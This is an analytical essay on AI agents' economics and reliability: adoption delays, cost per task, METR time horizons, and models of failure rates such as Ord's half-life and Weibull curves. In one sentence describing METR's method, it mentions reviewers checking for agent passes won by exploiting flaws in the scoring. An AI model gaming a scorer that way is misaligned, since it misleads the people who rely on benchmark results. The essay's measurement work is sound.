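In 1957, Zvi Griliches studied an earlier case of delay, the uneven spread of hybrid corn. Farmers in Iowa switched to the new seed within a few years in the 1930s, while those in Alabama started about a decade later. Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference. Seed companies developed varieties for the most lucrative areas first, and farmers switched faster where the extra yield was worth more. Sociologists objected that he gave too little weight to how farmers learned from one another. If Griliches was right, though, cost explains some of the delay that looks like inertia.

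In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern, with its full economic effects taking decades. The cases above partly support them. The Postal Service took its address-reading computers from tests at 20 sites to national use in about a year, but like the factory owners, it first fitted the new machines awkwardly into the old process. Letters that the sorting machines could not read went into trays and through a second machine about half an hour later. The Postal Service later had the computers read every letter on its first pass, which let it separate mail by destination instead of by whether the address was typed or handwritten. This change took years instead of the decades it took in factories.

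AT&T's history supports this explanation less well. A union fought the new system and the company had to persuade millions of callers to talk to a machine, yet installation was due to take less than two years. Like the Postal Service, AT&T controlled the whole process. Selling a system to thousands of separate companies is slower. Svanberg and colleagues note that firms resist change, that workers may oppose automation, and that salespeople for business software may close as few as 20% of their deals. In their model, if the number of customers served by shared vision systems grows by 20% a year, a large part of the work is automated within a decade. If it grows by 5% a year, reaching the full potential takes decades.

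Sarma and colleagues reply that software can reach users at once and may help with its own installation. This argument is stronger for agents than it would have been for address readers, because an agent that uses the same inbox and accounting program as the clerk does not need a new building or even a new program. But a company still has to decide who answers for the agent's mistakes and who takes over when it stops. The Postal Service needed 55 keying centres to take over when its address readers failed.

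## Is the cost of AI agents' work falling?

AI developers charge by the token, but companies that use agents care about the cost of a finished task. The price per token can fall while the cost per task rises, which is why some reports describe AI as getting much cheaper every year and others describe rising bills. Work that older agents could already do is getting cheaper very quickly. It is less clear whether the newest agents are getting cheaper on the longest tasks they can manage.

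Three quantities are easy to confuse: the price of a token from a model of fixed ability, the price of a token from the best model on sale, and the cost of a finished task. Suppose that last year a company used the best model for a job that would take a person one hour. The job used a million tokens at $10 per million, so it cost $10. This year a small model can do the same job with as many tokens at $1 per million, for $1. But the company uses the new best model, at $5 per million, for a job that would take a person eight hours and uses 10 million tokens. The price of a token has fallen by 90% at last year's level of ability and by half for the best model, but the cost of a task has risen from $10 to $50. The cost per hour of equivalent human work has fallen from $10 to $6.25.

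Long tasks use many tokens partly because an agent usually rereads the record of its work before each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the agent reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) lists the peak price that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged for its V4 Pro model in September 2026 as $1.32 per million tokens of new text read. At that rate, the reading costs about $3.40 for 50 steps and $13.30 for 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost. Real bills rise less steeply because providers discount text that the model has recently read and developers trim the record.

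### The price of a fixed ability

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured how fast the price of matching a given AI model's performance was falling. For each of six benchmarks, it took the score of a well-known model such as GPT-4 and found the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as well. It fitted an exponential trend to those models' prices per token, which fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

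One of its figures shows how much these rates depend on how they are measured. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4 falling 40-fold a year. But the cheapest qualifying price fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. GPT-4 also scored only 33% on this test, where guessing among the four options gives 25%, so a model that merely matches it is not much use to an employer, even at a very low price.

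Token prices also don't capture the full cost of an answer. Reasoning models, which developers began selling in late 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used on a whole test. In data from April 2024 to October 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

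These rates describe only the models that offered the best combination of score and price. When the researchers included the other models, the cost fell almost half as fast. They also left out price rises, which usually happened when the cheapest provider stopped offering an old model. A company that keeps an old model because a newer one breaks its agent would have to pay those higher prices.

The researchers' evidence was weakest on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software and is the test that most resembles an agent's job. They had only 21 prices from 19 models, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall in cost.

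In the newest estimate, *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman (2026), the price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, and found that the price fell four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. In their main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a drop that Tabarrok (2026) puts at roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. That is more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the 13-fold they estimate overall, so the example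 isn't typical of their data.

Altman's estimate of a tenfold fall every twelve months fits these results well. The remaining disagreement matters for a forecast, because a 5-fold yearly fall makes a task 125 times cheaper after three years and a 13-fold fall makes it about 2,200 times cheaper. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so neither rate may apply to customs declarations.

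Most of the fall comes from better software and smaller models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Dividing a 13-fold annual fall by that gain leaves a nearly 9-fold fall for everything else, including narrower profit margins. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost fell about threefold, so each of its tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

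Developers make many cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. According to the same article, heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a cheap model that matches an expensive one's score may fail more often on unusual cases, and part of the measured fall in price comes with a loss of reliability that the score doesn't measure.

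### The price of the best model

The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. In the flagship tier, an exponential trend explained only 3% of the variation in price, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

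Du's rates are much slower than Roodman's because they follow whichever models were on sale in a tier, without adjusting for improvements in the models' capabilities. The way Du sorted models into tiers may also flatten the flagship trend. Models were placed in that tier largely because they cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so one that became cheap would drop out of it.

Prices also depend on competition. In early 2025 DeepSeek sold a reasoning model for $0.55 per million tokens, 96% less than OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as evidence that the high price of reasoning reflected market power more than cost. A sudden price cut like this can look like a learning curve even if the cost of producing tokens hasn't fallen.

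| Quantity | Estimate | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, fixed score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Cost of a test, fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Cost per question, fixed score | Roodman | 13 times cheaper |
| Price per token, cheapest tier | Du | 1.9 times cheaper |
| Price per token, flagship tier | Du | No clear trend |
| Cost of a test, any score | Gundlach and colleagues | Flat or rising |

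The last row comes closest to measuring what it costs to run an agent. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a whole benchmark cost as much as before or more, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

### Has anyone fitted Wright's law to AI?

All of these studies relate price to time, as Moore's law does, rather than to cumulative production, as Wright's law does. The investment firm ARK Invest has applied Wright's law to AI chips, estimating production volumes from industry figures and Nvidia's accounts. ETF Trends quotes the firm's related claim that the cost of training AI falls by about half every nine months. ARK sells funds that invest in such technologies, and its claim is about the cost of training AI, not of running agents. Nobody seems to have published a Wright's law fit for tokens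 or finished tasks.

Sahal's shortcut, which divides the rate at which cost falls by the rate at which production grows, gives a rough estimate of how much chip prices fall as production grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, this implies that each doubling of production cuts the price of computing by about 26%, close to the 23% for solar panels.

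The shortcut doesn't work for AI ability. Combining the same growth in chips with Roodman's 13-fold fall gives a learning rate of 86%, nearly twice that of transistors. Since software explains most of the fall, chips are the wrong measure of production. Tokens sold or research done might be better, but no public series covers either well. Without such data, a forecaster can extrapolate the price over time but can't say what would happen if growth in AI use slowed.

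### Ord's hourly cost

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines what an agent costs per hour of the human work it does. It uses the 50% time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord defines the hourly cost as the agent's cost for a task of that length divided by the length. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become more expensive relative to people even as they become more capable.

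METR couldn't just give Ord its total spending on each model, because that total includes a lot of money that didn't improve the agents' results. METR gives agents generous budgets to find the best they can do, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its paper on the method, reports that most models stop improving far below the maximum budget.

Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches as the budget per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. He found each model's lowest hourly cost from the lowest such line that touches its curve. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon below that point and less than doubles it above. The curve eventually flattens into a plateau. Ord set the start of the plateau where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%,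 a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary.

An engineer in the chart costs at least $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour at its cheapest point but $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time. A task of that length would cost about $525 with o3 and at least $180 with an engineer. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. xAI's Grok 4 costs 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point and $13 where its performance begins to plateau.

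Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest points and at the start of their plateaus. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend comes partly from spending more on each task, and that practical use will therefore fall increasingly far behind it.

He acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which is needed to show a trend over time. He also noted that some curves jump at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until the last moment. METR based its estimates of the OpenAI prices on the expensive o1, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

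### What agents spent on each task

METR's public data on individual runs support a much more optimistic answer. They include the number of tokens the agent used on each task and the cost of having a person do it, so the agent's cost at market token prices can be compared with the person's. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, current leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next.

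The two results differ so much because one uses the budget an agent is allowed and the other uses what it actually spends. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $1 and a four-hour task for $10. METR estimates the horizon from successes and failures on tasks of every length, so success on the four-hour task raises it, perhaps to 1.6 hours. A tester who allows only $1 a task will cut off the four-hour task and measure a shorter horizon. To measure the full 1.6 hours, the tester has to allow $10 a task. Ord's method divides that $10 by 1.6 to get about $6 an hour, although the agent never spent more than $2.50 per hour of task length.

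In METR's data, the median cost of the one-to-two-hour tasks that GPT-5 completed was $1.29, but reaching a time horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10. Dividing the budget by the horizon overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could make hourly costs appear to rise when they are not rising.

Another way to test Ord's conclusion is to cap spending. Suppose a company stops any run that costs more than a set fraction of the human cost, and the horizon is the longest task the agent has an even chance of finishing within that cap. From 2024 on, this horizon doubled about every three months, whether there was no cap, a cap of a quarter of the human cost, or a cap of 1/32 of it. If higher spending had driven the trend, the tightest cap should have slowed it, but growth hardly slowed.

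This evidence has gaps too. Successful runs may have been on tasks that happened to be cheap, and a company also pays for failures. Counting failures noticeably raises the cost of o1 and o3, though it doesn't produce an upward trend. The data include only total tokens per run, so the calculation assumes that agents read and write equal amounts. Agents usually read far more than they write, and reading is cheaper per token, so this assumption probably overstates their costs. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which makes their costs harder to compare.

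The data on individual runs are more convincing evidence of what an ordinary task costs than Ord's chart, because they record what agents used, while Ord had to infer it. His warning still applies to a company that wants the most an agent can do, since the longest tasks it can complete do take a much larger budget.

The difference can decide whether a company uses an agent at all. Suppose an engineer costs $240 for a two-hour task, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and a $30 check catches every failure. At 3% of the engineer's cost, each agent attempt costs about $7. The whole process, with the engineer redoing the failures, averages about $157, so the agent is worth using. At the $120 an hour in Ord's figures for GPT-5, an attempt costs $240 and the whole process $390, which is more than the engineer alone. But if the 3% figure is right, even a free agent would save only another $7,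 because more than 90% of the $157 goes to checking and redoing the agent's work.

### How long would a high price last?

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive when it first appears, but argues that it soon gets cheaper. In its example, if costs fall tenfold a year, a complex web interface that costs $50,000 to copy with the first AI able to do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

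The same reasoning limits the delay implied by Ord's own figures. The cost of o3's work at its full horizon, $350 an hour, has to fall nearly threefold to match an engineer's. That takes five months at Roodman's rate and eight months if costs fall fivefold a year. Reaching a tenth of the engineer's price takes 16 months at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one. Both delays are short compared with those in self-driving. The delay would keep growing only if each new generation of agents started at a higher multiple of the human price, and there is no sign of that in the data on individual runs.

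Settling the dispute would require giving people and successive generations of agents the same tasks, with the same supporting software, and recording all costs, including those of failed runs. Ord's view implies that agents' cost as a fraction of human cost, on tasks at the agents' time horizons, will rise with each generation, while the data on METR's runs suggest that it will stay flat.

METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve more for the money than an agent does. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then ran six agents with large budgets. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the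 measurements, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the agents, the expenditure horizon was between zero and $3,000.

Agents were therefore the better buy for small budgets and people for larger ones, which is consistent with Ord's plateau. However, METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the comparison covers only one problem, which people had already optimised heavily. In most runs, about 70% to 90% of the spending on agents went on computing for their experiments, which token prices don't include. METR thinks a better setup could cut this computing cost a lot without changing the result much.

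### What heavy users spend

Some of the largest known bills are for OpenAI's own researchers. The median researcher there used about $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, and OpenAI put the figure at more than $600 by mid-August and $2,400 in November. At the $120 an hour in METR's chart, $2,400 would pay for 20 hours of an engineer's time every day. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

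These bills rose while the price of a given ability was falling, so the increase must come from more work, more expensive models or both. More work was clearly part of the cause. By mid-August the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, and the research staff as a whole logged about three agent workdays for every eight-hour human shift.

OpenAI calculates these amounts at the list prices a customer would pay. Running the models probably costs OpenAI less, and its researchers have less reason to economise than an outside company would because they don't pay the bill. But OpenAI can't sell the computing its researchers use, so if it is short of chips, it must think their work is worth close to the list price.

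Besides the bills, calculating the cost of a finished task requires knowing how many tasks agents completed at each date and how much human work each one replaced. A researcher whose spending rises from $600 to $2,400 may be paying four times as much for the same result, or getting ten times as much done at less than half the cost per task.

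## How fast are AI agents becoming more reliable?

The dispute over agents' hourly costs depends on METR's time horizons. The tests behind them are also the best public record of how agents' reliability has changed, because they give a success rate for every length of task. If the trend in METR's latest results holds, agents gain between half a nine and one nine a year on tasks of a fixed length. The range is wide because METR's data provide little evidence about the high success rates at which a company would stop checking agents' work.

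### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person up to about 30 hours. It times skilled contractors on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that the agent got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

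METR fits a curve to the results. An agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β). METR put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. That makes β about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 39% chance on a four-hour one.

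METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not the agent, which usually finishes several times faster. A long task is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system. 1,000 separate one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at once.

### From four minutes to a work week

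GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025, GPT-5 reached 137 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of its tasks took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of them.

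On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a suite with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found a doubling time of seven months. At the new rate, that length grows about tenfold each year.

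In that first paper, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. There is less evidence on the 80% horizons of the newest models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted an index of scores on many benchmarks into METR's units and estimated an 80% horizon of about 27 hours for the best models at the start of September, though that is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal research work.

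### What the statisticians dispute

Critics have mostly attacked the length of the horizons rather than their growth. In the worst case tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), errors in the human task times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

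METR's own estimates of the uncertainty are similar. Using a different but equally reasonable set of tasks could often halve or double a horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven if METR leaves out the tasks it has published, mainly because the model did so well on five published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon when the suite has so few of each length. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, where the suite seems to have had only six, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

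Nguyen and Fithian dispute the assumption behind METR's curve that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. They instead estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and found that it barely rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried.

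This weakens forecasts that count the doublings left before some target. Nobody knows whether difficulty will level off again or rise steeply for tasks that take a month. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far. Their estimates of the models' general ability, converted to METR's scale, match METR's horizons almost exactly. This suggests that METR's chart measures ability well, even where human time is a misleading unit.

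### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't report time horizons for success rates above 80%. It explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that it is hard to design short tasks and measure how long people take on them. A single broken task would also distort the result.

By the rule of three, showing a 99% success rate at one task length takes about 300 runs without a failure. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model across all lengths. Repeated runs of one task add little evidence, so those 300 runs would have to use mostly different tasks, more than the 228 METR has across all lengths.

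METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is plausible for the growth rate, but a forecaster who also wants a starting point has to assume a curve.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve available. Suppose an agent has the same chance λ of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance S of still being on track then falls as

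dS/dt = −λS

which gives S(t) = e^(−λt). Success drops to one half at h = ln 2/λ, so the curve is also

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has an even chance of getting through Monday's work has one chance in four of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for t gives a horizon of h·log₂(1/p) at success rate p. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a work week. The last two columns show the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the horizon at the higher success rate reaching it.

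| Success rate | Horizon of the 40-hour agent | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

Ord estimated in 2025 that each further nine would take about two years. At the new pace it takes one.

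Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. This implies that agents were poor at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. People seemed better at it. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord noted that the difference could also come from pooling people of different skill.

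### Testing the half-life

Under the half-life model, an agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, which can be checked wherever METR reports both. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so it did worse on short tasks than its half-life implied.

A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts, can fit both numbers. It has the form

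S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1 it is Ord's curve, and if k is below 1 the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. The ratio between the two horizons is 3.1^(1/k), which for GPT-5 gives a k of about 0.67. The next table, a new calculation, does the same for other models, then asks what each shape would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

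| Source of the shape | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | k | 99% horizon of a 40-hour agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | any | 3.1 | 1 | 35 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.83 | 14 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.67 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 11 | 0.47 | about 20 seconds |
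| Opus 4.6, ignoring failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours | just over 4 | 0.8 | about 10 minutes |

These figures run from 35 minutes to 20 seconds for an agent that METR would describe with the same 50% horizon. The choice of curve matters too. METR's formula, fitted to GPT-5's two horizons, gives about 9 minutes, while the Weibull curve gives 4. On other data, the curves are nearly the same in the middle. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential curve with METR's on mathematical programming problems and found that the two ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons. The curves differ in the tail, where there is little data and which a company has to consider when deciding whether to stop checking.

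The two rows for Opus 4.6 come from the same model on the same tasks. METR found that the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. The standard curve allows almost no such failures, so fitting it to them lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results.

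The rising ratios of 50% to 80% horizons are weak evidence that reliability is falling behind. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. But the older model's figures come from an earlier version of the suite, and in METR's tests the curve that best predicted unseen results had the same slope for every model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow equally fast. Forecasts that assume the gap will keep widening are therefore weakly supported too.

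Occasional failures on easy tasks may matter more. METR tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, partly because people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. If agents have a similar ceiling, they can't reach 99.9% reliability on even the shortest tasks, however long their 50% horizon grows. A chart of 50% and 80% horizons can't show such a ceiling.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

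In 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the rate declines during a task. His evidence included fits by Gus Hamilton, who found Weibull shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ruiqi Zhao discusses both in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) and argues that the data can't support a declining rate either.

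But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task the failure rate is constant. Across the whole set, the agent's 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 4.1 instead of the 3.1 expected if every task had the same constant failure rate. The agent fails most hard tasks early, leaving mainly easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall with length. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a Weibull shape below 1, or a METR curve with β below 1, is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise during each task.

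Repeated runs of the same task give more information than single runs because the task's difficulty stays the same. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, Ord's model would give an agent an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. In METR's data, that length is about 1/2.4 of the 50% horizon, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed four times in a row half the time on 17-hour tasks. Under Zhao's assumptions, this ratio suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, whereas the single-run curve seemed to show it falling.

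Even this holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that condition on generated problems in which a program could check every step. In four experiments on two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer problems' prompts. It is unknown whether agents working on real tasks behave the same way.

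If failures cluster at the start of long jobs, a company could have a person review the opening stage and leave the rest to the agent. If the tasks differ in difficulty instead, sorting them by difficulty would help more. In the example above, the agent's 99% horizon is about 9 minutes on the easy tasks and less than one minute on the hard ones.

### How many nines a year?

A forecast of reliability on a fixed kind of task depends more on the shape of the failure curve than on its cause. When the failure rate is low, Weibull failures are proportional to (t/s)^k, where t is the task's length, s grows in proportion to the agent's time horizon and k sets the curve's shape. Each tenfold rise in the horizon therefore cuts failures on a given task by a factor of 10^k. Horizons now grow tenfold a year, so an agent gains one nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures) each year if k is 1, two-thirds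 of a nine with GPT-5's k, and about half a nine with Opus 4.6's.

Suppose a company will let an agent work unsupervised on eight-hour jobs once it succeeds at 99% of them. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, agents would reach that threshold in about 14 months under the half-life model. They would take 25 months if their success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, and just over three years if it falls as Opus 4.6's does. All three estimates assume that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and that longer tasks get harder in the same way as current ones.

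Even the slowest of these rates, about half a nine a year, is as fast as the two or three nines in five years that Karpathy recalled from Tesla. METR's trend also reflects new models, larger budgets and better supporting software, whereas a reliability-growth model would count only improvements from repairs. Karpathy described each nine as taking the same amount of work, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that held for both Tesla's system and AI agents.

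### The longest task worth giving an agent

Price comes back in when success depends on length. If a check costs nothing and catches every failure, and a person redoes the failed tasks, an agent is worth using whenever its success rate exceeds its price as a share of the person's. With A for the cost of an attempt and H for the cost of a person doing the task, the condition is 2^(−t/h) > A/H, which gives a longest worthwhile task of

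t = h·log₂(H/A)

If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, it is worth trying on tasks up to about five half-lives long. An agent with a two-hour half-life is therefore worth trying on tasks of up to ten hours, although it completes only 3% of the ten-hour tasks.

If the agent retries until it succeeds and every attempt is independent, it needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. The average cost, A·2^(t/h), stays below H up to the same length.

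A tenfold price cut extends the longest task worth giving an agent by log₂(10), or about 3.3, half-lives, whatever the starting price. For the agent with a two-hour half-life, that raises the limit from 10 hours to about 17. Doubling the half-life to four hours raises it to 20. On METR's trend, agents achieve that doubling in 3.6 months, while a tenfold price cut takes a year at Altman's rate, so reliability gains currently raise the limit faster than price cuts do.

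When an agent's work has to be checked at a cost, cutting the agent's price barely raises the limit on task length. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, reviewing a model's work cost 24% as much as having an expert do the task. Adding that to the agent's own cost of 3% lowers the limit from five half-lives to 1.9. A tenfold price cut then raises it by only about 0.15 of a half-life, or 18 minutes for an agent with a two-hour half-life. Even if the agent were free, the limit would be 2.1 half-lives.

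### Why trying again helps less than it should

The retry argument depends on a second attempt having the same chance of success as the first. METR's results contradict this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

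Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Its first attempt at a task drawn from this range then has a 50% chance of success. If that attempt fails, the task is more likely to be one the agent never completes, so the second attempt has a 17% chance. If the agent keeps failing, the third attempt has a 10% chance and the fourth about 6%. Within four attempts, the agent completes 65% of the tasks, compared with 94% if the attempts were independent, and more attempts can't raise the total above two-thirds.

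If each agent attempt costs 3% of what a person costs and checking is free, it is worth trying up to four times before handing the task to a person. If each attempt also needs a review that costs 24% of what a person costs, a second attempt isn't worth making. The company needs a better agent or a person for tasks the agent always fails, and it can often identify those tasks from the results of earlier runs.

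Consistent failures are also easier to avoid, because a company can stop assigning an agent the kinds of task it always fails. If an agent has the same average failure rate but fails at random, the company can't predict which tasks it will fail.

### The Princeton measures

The Princeton group that published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues, treats consistency as one part of reliability. It ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one of questions that require a general assistant to search and use files, the other of simulated customer service. Besides accuracy, the group measured four things:

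- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is whether performance survives reworded instructions, failing tools or small changes in the software around the agent.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is whether the agent keeps to its limits, and how much harm it does when it doesn't.

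The models' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The researchers concluded that reliability has improved much less than capability.

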